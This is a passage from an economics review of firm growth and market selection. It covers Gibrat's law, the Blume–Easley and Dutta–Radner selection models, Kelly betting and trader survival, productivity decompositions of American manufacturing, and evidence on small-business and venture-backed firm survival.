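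Sutton (1997), in *Gibrat's Legacy*, and two other surveys of the 1990s concluded that the evidence did not support Gibrat's law. Santarelli and colleagues found that the law was neither generally valid nor systematically rejected, and that it held best among the largest firms and in some service industries. *Do Pareto-Zipf and Gibrat laws hold true* found that it held for large European firms, whether size was measured by assets, sales or employees. The study covered only firms that stayed above a minimum size in both years, so it left out the worst collapses.

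The law fails more consistently for volatility, which is how much growth varies from year to year. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (2024) reports that volatility is proportional to size to the power of about −0.2, and *Growth volatility and size* estimates −0.18. A company 100 times as large as another therefore has roughly 40% of its volatility. If Gibrat's law held in full, the two would be equally volatile. If the larger company were made up of 100 equal and independent businesses, its volatility would be a tenth of theirs. One reason the actual decline is smaller could be that the parts of a large company share managers and customers, so they tend to do well or badly together. In *Rethinking Volatility Scaling in Firm Growth*, Fontanelli, Napoletano and Secchi (2025) used French data and found a steep decline among small manufacturers that leveled off among larger ones.

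### What random growth leaves to strategy

Even if Gibrat's law held exactly, all managers could still be trying to grow their firms. Suppose every firm in the 50-year example adopts a plan that adds 3% a year to its growth. Each firm ends up more than four times as large as it would have been, but firms in the top 1% are still at least 27 times the median size and together hold 18% of output. Luck would determine which firms became the largest, even though strategy explained why they grew.

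Strategy could also account for some of the differences between firms, even if its effect is hard to see in yearly figures. Suppose that firms' long-run growth rates differ with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and that luck adds yearly variation with a standard deviation of 20 points. In a single year, the lasting differences account for only about 1% of the variance in growth. But they add up over time, while good and bad years partly cancel out. After 50 years, luck has contributed a variance of 2 to log size (50 × 0.2²) and the lasting differences have contributed 1 ((50 × 0.02)²), a third of the total. Growth that looks random over a few years is therefore weak evidence that firms do not differ.

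About half of all American start-ups fail within five years, and the rest grow at very different speeds. In *The Nature of Firm Growth*, Sterk, Sedláček and Pugsley (2021) used census data to estimate that most of these differences come from characteristics the firms had at the start, not from lasting shocks that hit them later. This is evidence against a purely random explanation of growth, but not necessarily evidence for strategy. A software company, for example, has better prospects for expansion than a barbershop, even if the barber is ambitious.

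Gibrat's law limits what strategy can explain. If ambitious managers could keep their firms growing faster than others, and came to run most of the largest firms, large firms should generally grow faster than small ones. Ajit Singh and Geoffrey Whittington found a weak tendency of this kind among British companies between 1948 and 1960, but it was statistically significant in only 3 of 21 industries. Most later studies of surviving firms found either no difference or faster growth among small firms.

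Axtell objected that random-growth models contain no economic variables. A shock is just a number, so a clever decision and a lucky one look the same in the models, and they don't explain why a firm would expand when it had the chance. Gibrat's assumption that firms do not affect one another also leaves out competition, since in most markets one firm's expansion takes customers from others.

Chance can also influence lobbying by determining which firms grow large enough to afford it. A company might hire lobbyists only after careful calculation, yet be able to afford them because of one exceptional year.

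## Whether competition leaves only profit-maximizers: the formal results

Random-growth models leave out competition, so they cannot show whether it removes badly run firms. The market selection hypothesis holds that competition removes firms that do not maximize profit and, in financial markets, traders with wrong beliefs.

Friedman's argument about firms contains two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that firms disappear if they do not maximize profit. The second is that the economy then ends up where it would have been if every firm had maximized profit from the start. Koopmans objected to the second claim.

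### Growth out of retained earnings

A simple mechanism for the first claim is that the most profitable firms have the most money to reinvest, so they grow fastest. The argument goes back to Winter's *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). His *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971) returned to it with a model of a competitive industry. Suppose two firms start with $1 million each and reinvest everything they earn. One earns 10% a year and the other 8%. The more profitable firm has 71% of their combined capital after 50 years, 86% after a century and 97.5% after two centuries. The other firm keeps growing, but its share of the industry becomes negligible.

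This example assumes that the returns never change. Blume and Easley note that Nelson and Winter made a similar assumption when they derived as-if maximization as a long-run result. Prices were fixed and every firm could use the same technology, so the same kind of firm was always best.

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, let prices change with output. In their model each firm has one owner, who cannot borrow, lend or buy shares in other firms. A firm can therefore spend on inputs only what its owner kept from the last period's revenue. Doubling a firm's inputs doubles its output one period later, and prices adjust until all output is sold. A profit-maximizing firm turns the money it has into the most valuable output it can, while other firms follow some worse rule.

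The owner separately decides how much revenue to spend on personal consumption. This decision depends on the owner's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. An owner with a discount factor of 0.95 gives next year's satisfaction 95% as much weight as this year's.

Blume and Easley proved that if one owner's discount factor multiplied by the firm's gross return on investment stays higher than another's, the second firm's share of all capital shrinks to nothing. When two owners are equally patient, a maximizer with consistently higher returns drives out a non-maximizer, as Friedman expected. But patience can make up for lower returns. Suppose one firm earns 8% and its owner has a discount factor of 0.95, while another earns 6% and its owner has a discount factor of 0.98. The products are 0.95 × 1.08 = 1.026 and 0.98 × 1.06 = 1.039. If the returns stay the same, the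 less profitable firm wins because its owner reinvests more.

A badly run firm also survives if no other firm makes its product, because as its output fell, the price would rise without limit, and so would its return.

### Profit-maximizers who never settle down

The second claim can fail even if every firm maximizes profit. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two firms buy the same input. From each unit, the first firm makes one unit of bread and a tenth of a unit of butter, and the second makes one unit of butter and almost no bread. Consumers like to eat bread and butter together, so they don't readily replace one with the other.

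If the first firm has too much money, it floods the market with bread. Consumers want more bread only if they also have more butter, so the price of bread collapses and the firm loses most of its money. It can then afford few inputs, so bread becomes scarce and expensive. The firm recovers and floods the market again. Both owners foresee this, but they have nowhere else to put their savings, and with the preferences Blume and Easley gave them, they reinvest the same share of revenue every time.

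These swings die out if consumers are flexible enough, but continue forever if a 10% change in the relative price of bread and butter changes the proportions people buy by less than about 4%. When the response is about 3.3%, for example, Blume and Easley's equations imply that the bread firm alternates between buying 36% and 79% of the inputs. A model in which all firms maximize profit would place the economy at its unique competitive equilibrium, where the bread firm buys 54% every time. If consumers are even less flexible, the swings become chaotic.

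Competition can also favor inefficient firms. Blume and Easley added two generalist firms, one of which makes 0.3 units of bread and 0.7 of butter from each unit of input. This firm is inefficient, because splitting that unit between the specialists would give the same amount of bread and 0.76 of butter. Yet when consumers are very inflexible, the specialists lose all their capital and only the two generalists survive. An entrant with the bread specialist's technology and a third of all the capital would lose it too.

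The likely reason is that a firm selling both goods has steadier revenue. A specialist that doubles its money in one period and loses 60% in the next has lost 20% overall, even though its average return is 20%. Blume and Easley point out that if the specialists merged, they would drive out the generalists, because the merged firm could divide its money between bread and butter.

This is a stronger version of Nelson and Winter's warning that prices can change which firm is more profitable. But the examples assume that consumers are quite unwilling to substitute and that owners cannot invest elsewhere. The examples prove that competition can fail in this way, but not that it often does.

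### A profitable policy that ends in failure

Blume and Easley's 2002 model has no randomness. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, studied firms whose earnings vary at random and concluded that profit-maximizers are certain to fail.

In the simplest version of Dutta and Radner's model, a firm's earnings have a mean of m and a variance of s per year. Earnings add to its capital, while losses and payments to its owners reduce it. The firm fails when its capital reaches zero. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of all payments to the owners, discounted at the market interest rate r. They rejected discounting earnings instead, because a firm maximizing discounted earnings would never pay its owners anything.

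Money kept in the firm protects it against a run of losses. The more it already has, the less protection another dollar adds. A dollar paid out is worth exactly a dollar to the owners, so the best policy is to keep everything until the capital reaches a ceiling b, and then pay out whatever exceeds it. The ceiling is

b = 2 ln(λ/θ) / (λ + θ)

where θ = (√(m² + 2rs) − m)/s and λ = (√(m² + 2rs) + m)/s.

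A firm with a ceiling can never build up enough capital to be safe. However well it has done, a long enough run of losses could use up everything it has, and it faces this risk for as long as it exists. Eventually such a run occurs. The average time until the firm fails, starting with capital y, is

T = (s/2m²) e^(2mb/s) (1 − e^(−2my/s)) − y/m

Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, so it loses money in about three years out of ten. If it caps its cash reserves at $6 million and starts with that much, it lasts 2e³(1 − e⁻³) − 6, or about 32 years, on average. That cap is the most profitable one when the interest rate is about 9.3%. At lower interest rates the most profitable cap is higher, so the firm lasts longer.

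| Interest rate | Most profitable ceiling | Average life, starting at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $4.4 million | 12 years |
| 9.3% | $6.0 million | 32 years |
| 5% | $8.4 million | 121 years |
| 3% | $10.5 million | about 370 years |

Failure is certain at every rate, though few people would worry about a firm that lasts 370 years on average.

Now suppose that the firm pays its owners a fixed amount w each year and keeps the rest. If w is less than m, the chance that it never fails is

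1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

With $6 million to start and payments of $0.5 million a year, the firm's chance of surviving indefinitely is 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78%. Its capital grows by an average of $0.5 million a year, so if it survives the early years, it will probably have enough to cover any later run of losses.

At an interest rate of 9.3%, this safety lowers the value of what the firm's owners receive to about $4.8 million, compared with about $10.8 million for the firm with the ceiling. The rest of the money accumulates in the firm and never reaches them.

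### Would anyone finance such a firm?

Investors would not put $6 million into a firm whose payments are worth $4.8 million. But if the firm paid them $0.7 million a year, the payments would be worth about $6.3 million, and the firm would still have a 59% chance of lasting forever. Investors who could do no better elsewhere would accept this, although the firm is far from maximizing profit.

Dutta and Radner's second result generalizes this. The most productive firms can pay investors less than the maximum if few firms are equally productive, or if starting a firm requires no spending that can't be recovered. Under either condition, only the least productive firms that still find investors have to maximize profit.

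New firms do not change the result. If ten firms with the $6 million ceiling and ten that pay out $0.7 million open every year, the number with the ceiling levels off at about 320 (ten a year times an average life of 32 years). About six of each year's ten other firms never fail, so there are at least 590 of them after a century and 5,900 after a thousand years. The profit-maximizers therefore make up about a third of the industry after 100 years and about 5% after 1,000, though few industries stay the same for that long.

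Dutta and Radner considered the possibility that a firm that runs out of money can raise more, and found that a profit-maximizing firm could then survive indefinitely through repeated rescues. But if each rescue costs more than the last, its owners will eventually give up and sell the assets for scrap.

Imitation would make the market selection hypothesis hold only if other firms could copy the most productive one instantly and without limit. With any delay, some investors would back firms that don't maximize profit. The slow spread of better practices among the Indian textile mills suggests such delays can be long.

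Dutta and Radner count firms rather than wealth, which affects how to read their result. In a related model they mention, by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram (1992), firms that aim to survive come to make up most of the population, but the few remaining profit-maximizers hold most of the wealth.

### Why the two models disagree

The two models differ in what they count as maximizing profit, and in several other assumptions.

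| | Blume and Easley (2002) | Dutta and Radner (1999) |
|---|---|---|
| What a maximizer maximizes | Revenue from the money kept in the firm | Discounted payments to the owners |
| Luck | None | Earnings vary at random, and a firm fails if its capital runs out |
| Additional capital | As productive as the capital before it | Less productive, or no more productive than cash |
| Product prices | Change with output | Not modeled |
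| What counts as success | A share of all capital | Still being in business |

The first row accounts for most of the disagreement. Blume and Easley treat how much an owner withdraws as a matter of patience, so an owner who withdraws a lot can still run a profit-maximizing firm. Dutta and Radner count the choice of how much to withdraw as part of maximizing profit. Dutta and Radner also note that in Nelson and Winter's model, where profit means earnings, the market would select the profit-maximizers if firms were fully rational.

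Dutta and Radner's result that the maximizers are certain to fail also depends on luck. Without it, a firm that earned money every year would need no reserves and would never run out of cash. Blume and Easley conjecture that if their own model included uncertainty, competition would favor firms with the highest expected logarithm of revenue, the same idea behind the Kelly rule in gambling.

### Betting for growth

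In 1956 John Kelly worked out how much to bet when the odds are favorable and the bet can be repeated many times. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. Someone who bets everything on each toss has the highest expected wealth, but the first tail will ruin them. Betting half of one's money each time gains 10% per toss on average, but 100 tosses with the expected 60 heads multiply the gambler's money by 1.5⁶⁰ × 0.5⁴⁰, which leaves about 3% of it.

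The Kelly rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which is its long-run growth rate. Here that means betting 20% each time. The same 100 tosses then multiply the gambler's money by 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5.

In a financial market, the odds depend on what other traders do. Blume and Easley studied such a market in 1992, using claims that pay $1 if a particular event happens and nothing otherwise. They found that the market favors the trader whose wealth share has the highest expected growth rate. A trader achieves this by saving at least as much as anyone else and dividing the savings among the claims in proportion to the true probabilities. With the biased coin, this means putting 60% in claims on heads and 40% in claims on tails. If only one trader follows this rule, that trader eventually holds all the wealth.

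Other rules can also be rational. A very cautious trader might sensibly choose a safer portfolio and lose market share to someone whose rule doesn't make sense for any goal. Here too, competition selects for growth, which may not be what the trader wants.

Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed in 1990 that traders with wrong beliefs can earn higher average returns because they take more risk. But a high average return does not guarantee lasting wealth, as the gambler who bets half shows, so Blume and Easley argue that the 1990 result does not settle who survives. In a 1991 paper, De Long and colleagues found that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market, but their model took prices as given. If overconfident traders owned most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and better-informed traders might profit from them.

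### The survival index

Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, let traders choose how much to save in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event. Sandroni found that when traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive. Blume and Easley showed that survival depends only on patience and beliefs, so a cautious trader is no longer at a disadvantage.

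Traders with wrong beliefs lose money because they give up wealth in the outcomes they consider unlikely. Someone who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time is practically certain that, in the long run, about 60% of tosses will be heads, and will gladly sell claims that pay only if about half are. About half the tosses do land heads, which leaves the trader with little wealth.

In Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, each trader has a survival index:

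survival index = ln β − Σ ρ(s) ln(ρ(s)/ρᵢ(s))

Here β is the trader's discount factor, ρ(s) is the true probability of event s, and ρᵢ(s) is the probability the trader gives it. The sum is the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs from the truth, which is zero if the beliefs are correct and rises as they become less accurate. A trader whose index is lower than someone else's eventually has almost nothing.

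Suppose the coin is fair. Anna knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95, so her index is ln 0.95, or about −0.051. Ben has a discount factor of 0.98 but believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time. His relative entropy is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204, so his index is ln 0.98 − 0.0204, or about −0.041. Ben's index is higher, so he ends up with nearly everything even though he is wrong about the coin. Anna would need a discount factor above about 0.96 to beat him.

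This can take a long time. If they start with equal wealth and have logarithmic preferences, so each saves a fixed share of their wealth, Ben has a 69% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses and a 95% chance after 1,000.

With these preferences, the price of a claim is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. In the long run, the price of a claim that pays $1 on heads will therefore be close to 60 cents, although it is worth 50. Because of Ben's patience, the market price is not the best available estimate of the claim's value.

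If traders are equally patient, prices become more accurate. Suppose two traders with equal wealth believe the chance of heads is 50% and 60%, so a contract paying $1 on heads starts at 55 cents. If the coin lands heads, the second trader's share of the wealth rises to 54.5% and the price to about 55.5 cents. A statistician who initially considered the two beliefs equally likely would revise the odds in the same way. Over many tosses of a fair coin, the first trader's share grows and the price approaches 50 cents. But if nobody has correct beliefs, the price settles at the beliefs of whoever is closest to the truth.

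The price may never settle if traders tie for the highest index. For example, if two equally patient traders bet on a fair coin, and one believes the chance of heads is 60% while the other believes it is 40%, each will at times own almost all the wealth, and the price will keep moving between their beliefs.

These results also assume that the total amount of goods stays within fixed limits. Blume and Easley warn that the results may fail if the economy grows too quickly, a serious limitation for economies that have been growing for two centuries.

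### When some bets are unavailable

Real markets are incomplete, meaning that traders cannot buy claims on some events. A trader who knows others are mistaken may therefore have no way to bet against them.

Suppose the only investment is shares in one company, and some traders are too optimistic about it. They push up the price, so better-informed traders expect lower returns and choose to spend more now. If the optimists save 95% of their wealth each year and the others save 93%, both groups earn the same return on their shares, but the optimists' wealth grows about 2% a year faster. If the two groups start with equal wealth, the optimists own 89% of the total after a century. Blume and Easley constructed cases like this, where the informed traders' share of wealth shrinks toward zero because they make the best choice for themselves.

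Preferences matter again in such markets. Sandroni pointed out that traders with correct beliefs and logarithmic preferences still have an advantage, because their saving does not depend on the returns they expect. Information may not help much if it is expensive. Emanuela Sciubba found in 2005 that uninformed traders do not disappear when informed traders have to pay for their information.

The same problem affects firms that depend on outside investors, which Blume and Easley added to their model in their 2002 paper. If all investors forecast correctly, no inefficient firm ever receives money, so competition has none to eliminate. If some investors are wrong, an inefficient firm can last as long as its backers do. In one example, an investor always puts an eighth of his savings into a technology that produces 20% less than an available alternative. A second investor has forecasts that would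 be correct if everyone shared them. She drives him out only if she starts with more than 99.94% of the wealth, because his mistakes change the prices she is trying to predict. This threshold depends on how Blume and Easley assumed she would divide her money between the good firms. With some other rules, she drives him out whatever share of the wealth she starts with.

### Competition can reward growth that owners don't want

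In these models, firms and traders that keep more of their money tend to last longer or end up with a larger share of the wealth. This supports the idea that competition could produce a population of growing firms whatever their founders wanted. However, the reasons for keeping the money differ. The patient owner in Blume and Easley's model reinvests because she cares about the future, while the long-lived firms in Dutta and Radner's model keep money that their owners would rather have, as Jensen's oil companies did.

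A firm's long life is therefore weak evidence that it serves its owners well. In the example above, the firm that closes after 32 years on average is worth more than twice as much to its owners as the one with a 78% chance of lasting forever. The longer-lived firm also doesn't necessarily produce more. With a fixed technology, it grows by accumulating retained earnings as cash, not by opening new factories.

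Takeovers could weaken this kind of selection. The firm that pays out $0.5 million a year is worth about $4.8 million to its owners when it has $6 million in capital, but a buyer who introduced the profit-maximizing ceiling would have a firm worth $10.8 million. At $20 million in capital, the gap would be about $19 million. The firms safest from bankruptcy would then be the most attractive targets. Dutta and Radner left takeovers out of their model, but they expect that if takeovers are moderately expensive, the threat of one would limit cash accumulation without ending it.

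## Whether firms that do not grow disappear: the evidence from industries

The models in which competition favors firms that keep their money rest on assumptions about prices, luck and borrowing, so they cannot show how strong competitive pressure is on real firms. Economists have measured this pressure mainly by comparing how much an industry improves because better producers displace worse ones with how much it improves because existing producers change. They usually study productivity, which is output relative to the labor and other inputs used, rather than growth. Their results are still relevant to growth, because an industry that is slow to lose its inefficient firms is unlikely to lose efficient ones merely for staying small.

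### Splitting an industry's progress into parts

These measurements apply the Price equation to factories, with productivity as the trait. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, split the change in an industry's average productivity into five terms:

ΔP = Σ s₀Δp + Σ (p₀ − P₀)Δs + Σ ΔpΔs + Σ s₁(p₁ − P₀) − Σ s₀(p₀ − P₀)

Here p is a plant's productivity, s is its share of the industry's jobs or output, and P is average productivity weighted by those shares. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the period. The first three sums cover plants that stay open, the fourth covers new plants, and the last covers plants that close.

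In this invented example, an industry begins with three brickworks. One closes and a new one opens.

| Brickworks | Share of jobs at start | Share of jobs at end | Output per worker at start | Output per worker at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 10 | 12 |
| B | 40% | 30% | 8 | 9 |
| C | 20% | Closed | 5 | Closed |
| D | Not yet open | 20% | Not yet open | 9 |

Average output per worker rises from 8.2 to 10.5, and the five terms add up to the difference of 2.3.

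| Term | Source of the change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Within | A and B become more productive | +1.20 |
| Between | Jobs shift from B to A, which was better to begin with | +0.20 |
| Cross | Jobs shift to A, which also improved more | +0.10 |
| Entry | D opens, and is better than the old average | +0.16 |
| Exit | C closes, and was worse than the old average | +0.64 |

If no plants opened, the between and exit terms together would be the selection part of the Price equation, and the within and cross terms together would be the part that measures change within surviving plants. New plants need a separate term because they have no earlier values to compare with.

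The credit that new plants get depends on what they are compared with. D is above the old average of 8.2, so it adds 0.16. Foster and colleagues also use a second method, adapted from Zvi Griliches and Haim Regev, which compares every plant with the midpoint of the old and new averages. That midpoint is 9.35, so D subtracts 0.07. In 2015 Marc Melitz and Sašo Polanec argued for comparing new plants with the surviving plants at the end of the period, because otherwise newcomers get credit for progress that everyone made. The survivors, A and B, average almost 10.9 by then, so D subtracts 0.38. Applied to Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, this method gave much more weight than the older methods did to shifts of market share among surviving firms.

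### American factories from 1977 to 1992

Foster and colleagues applied the first two methods to all of American manufacturing. The table shows the results of the second method, for productivity relative to labor, equipment and materials combined.

| Period | Total growth in productivity | Share from change within plants | Share from shifts between plants | Share from new plants replacing closed ones |
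|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–87 | 10.2% | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| 1977–82 | 2.7% | 49% | 26% | 25% |
| 1982–87 | 7.3% | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| 1987–92 | 3.3% | 49% | 17% | 34% |

Most of the decade's progress came from plants that improved. Replacement and shifts between plants mattered more in periods that included a slump, partly because weak plants shrink or close when orders fall and partly because the surviving plants improved less.

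By the first method, change within plants accounts for 48% over the same decade, shifts between plants for −8%, the cross term for 34% and replacement for 26%. The cross term is large because plants that became more productive also sold more. This is hard to classify as selection or learning, because the plant improved, which is change within the firm, and customers then bought more from it, which is selection. The second method divides the cross term equally between change within plants and shifts between plants, so its figure for change within plants is 17 points higher.

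The cross term can also turn negative. It was −14% when Foster and colleagues measured output per hour and weighted plants by hours worked instead of output, because many plants raised output per hour while cutting jobs. The average steelworker worked in a mill with 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985. Output per hour in the steel industry rose by about 30% between 1977 and 1987, nearly all of it within plants. These mills became fitter by shrinking, so job growth is a poor sign of success in such an industry.

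By both methods, replacement accounts for about a quarter of the industry's progress. The methods agree because the plants that closed and those that opened had nearly equal shares of output, 22% and 21%, so it makes little difference which average plants are compared with. But much of that quarter is not evidence of selection. If plants had closed and opened at random, replacing a fifth of the industry would still have accounted for roughly a fifth of its progress, since new plants would have shared in the general improvement.

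Foster and colleagues emphasize that the actual contribution was larger than this. On the broad measure of productivity, plants that closed had been only about 4% less productive than those that stayed open, or about 2% less after adjusting for industry. Since they made 22% of the output, losing them accounts for between 0.4 and 0.9 points of the 10.2-point rise in the average. Selection looks stronger in output per hour, where the plants that closed had been 17% behind and losing them accounts for about four points of the 21-point rise.

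The same records show both selection and learning among young plants. Of the plants that opened between 1972 and 1977, those that closed during the next ten years had started with output per hour about 17% below that of established plants. Those that survived had started about 6% below and were within 2% by 1987.

The length of the period studied also affects the result. In American data, plants that close within a year have about 2% of all jobs, while those that close within ten years have 28%. Studies therefore find that replacement contributes little over a year but a lot over a decade. In the studies Foster and colleagues reviewed, which covered the United States, Taiwan, Colombia and Israel, change within plants accounted for 23% to 100% of growth in broad productivity.

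Car repair was more like a pure case of selection. Output per worker in American repair shops rose by about 2.4% between 1987 and 1992, and the replacement of closed shops by new ones accounted for slightly more than all of the increase. Shops that closed had been 16% less productive than shops that lasted. Yet small shops did not disappear. About 80% of shops had an average of one to four workers, and employment in this smallest class grew by 18%, while it fell by 12% in shops with 50 or more workers. Openings and closures accounted for most of the jobs gained and lost in the smallest class. Foster and colleagues call their findings for this industry exploratory, because few researchers had used the data before. If the findings hold, they suggest that competition can remove unproductive firms without removing small ones.

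### Do better firms grow faster?

A productive firm should also take customers from its rivals, as the low-cost paint maker did in the example of Nelson and Winter's model. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, tested this on 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly between 2000 and 2007. They first split the growth of output per worker in each industry into change within firms and shifts between firms. In the median industry, shifts between firms contributed 10% of the growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in Britain and −1% in Germany. Selection was no stronger in the more market-oriented American and British economies than in the other two.

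These figures leave out closures and new firms, because Dosi and colleagues could not tell from the data whether a firm had closed or only stopped reporting. The sample also excludes firms with fewer than 20 employees, and all its American firms were listed on the stock exchange. The figures therefore test whether established firms take business from one another, but they are weak evidence on whether bad firms close.

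Dosi and colleagues then estimated how a firm's growth depends on its productivity. In the median industry the result was close to

g(t) = 0.2π(t) − 0.2π(t−1)

where g(t) is the growth of the firm's sales in year t and π(t) is the logarithm of its output per worker relative to the industry. The two coefficients cancel if productivity stays the same. A firm that is 10% more productive than its rivals year after year grows no faster than they do. If it was level with them last year and has now pulled 10% ahead, its sales grow about 2% faster this year, and next year the advantage in growth is gone.

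In the data, productivity explained between 14% and 19% of the differences in firms' growth, depending on the country, and almost all of that came from changes in productivity. The level of productivity explained next to nothing, even though some firms in the same industry were several times as productive as others. Most models of selection predict instead that a firm with a lasting lead in efficiency will grow faster for as long as the lead lasts. When Dosi and colleagues compared averages over three or four years, to smooth out good and bad years, productivity still explained only 10% to 15%. Even these figures may be too high, because a sudden rise in demand increases both a firm's sales and its measured output per worker.

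One possible reason is that official industries are too broad. A maker of small cheap cars doesn't compete with a maker of sports cars, though both belong to the car industry, so a productivity gap between them doesn't lead customers to switch from one to the other. Within each smaller market, an improvement could still win business, which would explain why changes in productivity matter even though levels do not. Dosi and colleagues suggest this but could not test it without finer data. Another reason they mention is that some efficient firms are satisfied with their size, in which case efficiency would let a firm grow without forcing it to.

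Selection was somewhat stronger among smaller firms in Britain and the United States, where productivity explained more of the growth of firms with fewer than 250 employees than of larger ones. The two groups were similar in France, and the German results varied by industry. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) studied newly founded American firms in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* and again found that growth followed changes in productivity. The link was stronger in services, in low-technology industries and in industries not dominated by a few large firms.

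In the United States, the link between productivity and growth has weakened. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) found that jobs now move between firms less than they used to because firms respond less to the shocks that hit them individually, even though those shocks have become more varied. A firm that became more productive added fewer jobs than a similar firm would have in earlier decades. Among young high-technology firms, the response after 2000 was about half its 1990s peak in manufacturing and two-thirds of its peak across the whole economy. They also found suggestive evidence that this weaker response has slowed national productivity growth.

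*Online Appendix for "Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity"* describes a model in which productivity reflects a firm's technical efficiency and potentially the demand for its products. The weaker response therefore applies to firms that are doing well for either reason. It may have arisen because hiring and firing became more costly. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Simon Mongey showed in 2021 that growing market power could have a similar effect, because a firm with little competition can respond to lower costs by keeping its price and taking a larger profit. Under either explanation, an inefficient firm faces less pressure from a better rival than it did in the 1990s.

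### What keeps a plant open

Statistics usually record what a plant's output sold for, not how many tons or loaves it made. Suppose one bakery makes 100 loaves per hour of work and sells them at $1 each, while another makes 80 and sells them at $1.50 because it is the only bakery in its town. The second looks more productive, at $120 an hour against $100, although it makes fewer loaves per hour.

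*Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) separates efficiency from price by studying industries whose plants report quantities and prices separately, among them bread, ready-mixed concrete and ice. Technically efficient plants tend to charge less, so revenue understates their efficiency, while plants with strong demand charge more and seem more efficient than they are. Both efficiency and demand helped plants survive, but demand had the larger effect. Earlier studies had mixed up the two and so underestimated the effect of each. New plants also charged lower prices than established ones, so studies based on revenue underestimate their efficiency.

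Survival therefore depends on profitability, as Alchian claimed, and efficiency is only one part of profitability. The 2017 study of new American firms seems to contradict this, since it found that relative productivity helped firms survive but relative profitability had no significant effect. But new firms often lose money while they build up a business, so their early profits may be a poor guide to their prospects. The study also found that all these measures together explained only a modest part of which firms closed.

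The importance of demand mostly helps firms that don't grow. A restaurant with loyal customers or a concrete plant far from the next one can stay open at its present size even if larger rivals have lower costs.

### Does growth itself protect a firm?

Bruce Phillips and Bruce Kirchhoff reported in 1989 that new American firms that grew were more than twice as likely to survive for six years as those that did not. Such a comparison would favor growing firms even if growth had no effect on survival. For example, if each year 10% of the firms that have not yet grown hire their first extra worker, and 15% of all firms then close at random, 52% of the firms that ever hired will survive six years, compared with 30% of those that never did. The gap arises only because firms that close early have less time to hire.

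To compare firms fairly, researchers have to start with firms open on the same date, measure their growth up to then, and see which close afterwards. Alex Coad, Julian Frankish, Richard Roberts and David Storey did this in 2013 for several thousand new British businesses, using a bank's records. They compared a new business to a gambler who wins and loses mostly by luck and has to leave when the chips run out. If the gambler bets one chip at a time and wins 52% of the time, the chance of eventually going broke after starting with k chips is (0.48/0.52)ᵏ, which is 67% with five chips, 45% with ten and 20% with twenty.

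In this model, winning protects a gambler only by adding chips. Someone who has built up five chips to ten has the same 45% risk of going broke as someone who started with ten. Past growth should therefore improve survival among firms that started at the same size, but make no difference among firms that are the same size now.

Coad and colleagues found that year-to-year growth was close to random, and that businesses survived longer if they had started larger or had grown since. Age cannot explain this, because all the businesses were the same age. But a firm's present size is its starting size plus its later growth, so the finding could mean that being larger protects a firm, whether or not it is still growing.

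A firm can also add to its chips without increasing its sales. A bakery does this every year if it earns a steady profit and leaves some of it in the bank. If it spends the money on a second shop instead, its sales rise and its reserves fall, at least until the new shop pays for itself. Reserves also protect the long-lived firms in Dutta and Radner's model.

Many owners never intend to expand, as Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley showed in *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (2011), using a survey of Americans who were about to start a business. About three-quarters wanted a business they could manage themselves or with a few employees, and the rest wanted it to grow as large as possible. Most planned to provide an ordinary service to existing customers, as plumbers, lawyers, estate agents and shopkeepers do. More than half gave reasons other than income for starting, such as being their own boss.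 Hurst and Pugsley also found that most small businesses that survive stay small.

This is strong evidence against the idea that every firm must grow or close, but it doesn't show that staying small is safe. An industry can be full of small firms even if each lasts only a few years. In car repair, the number of small shops held up partly because new ones replaced those that failed. Hurst and Pugsley's evidence would be more decisive if it compared the closure rates of firms whose owners wanted to expand with those of similar firms whose owners did not.

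### Which firms have to grow

These findings suggest that the pressure on non-growing firms is generally weak. Inefficient plants close more often, and being very small is risky, but an established, profitable firm can usually stay the size it is. The pressure is much stronger where large size lowers costs, or where a firm depends on investors who bought in for growth.

In retailing, a firm that does not grow can lose out to rivals that do. In a 2006 study, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that virtually all the productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s came from new stores displacing less productive ones that closed. Many of the productive new stores belonged to national chains. An independent grocer competing with such a chain could lose customers without having become any worse at its work, because the chain had grown and could buy more cheaply. New Italian manufacturers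 that started too small were under similar pressure until they reached an efficient size.

Venture capital funds invest in young companies and usually have to return the money within about ten years. Suppose a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies for a fifth of the shares, and its investors expect to triple their money. If five companies provide all the returns, each has to become worth $300 million. If a company stops growing and earns a steady profit but is worth only $10 million, the fund's share is worth $2 million, less than the $5 million it invested. The fund will probably refuse to invest more and may press for a sale.

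Such a company can survive without the fund's help if it earns more than it spends. But many companies backed by venture capital spend far more than they earn to expand, and they close when nobody will fund another year. Investors select for growth here by supplying or withholding money, whether or not customers like the product. Founders who know this plan for growth before they ask for money, so selection and planning work together.

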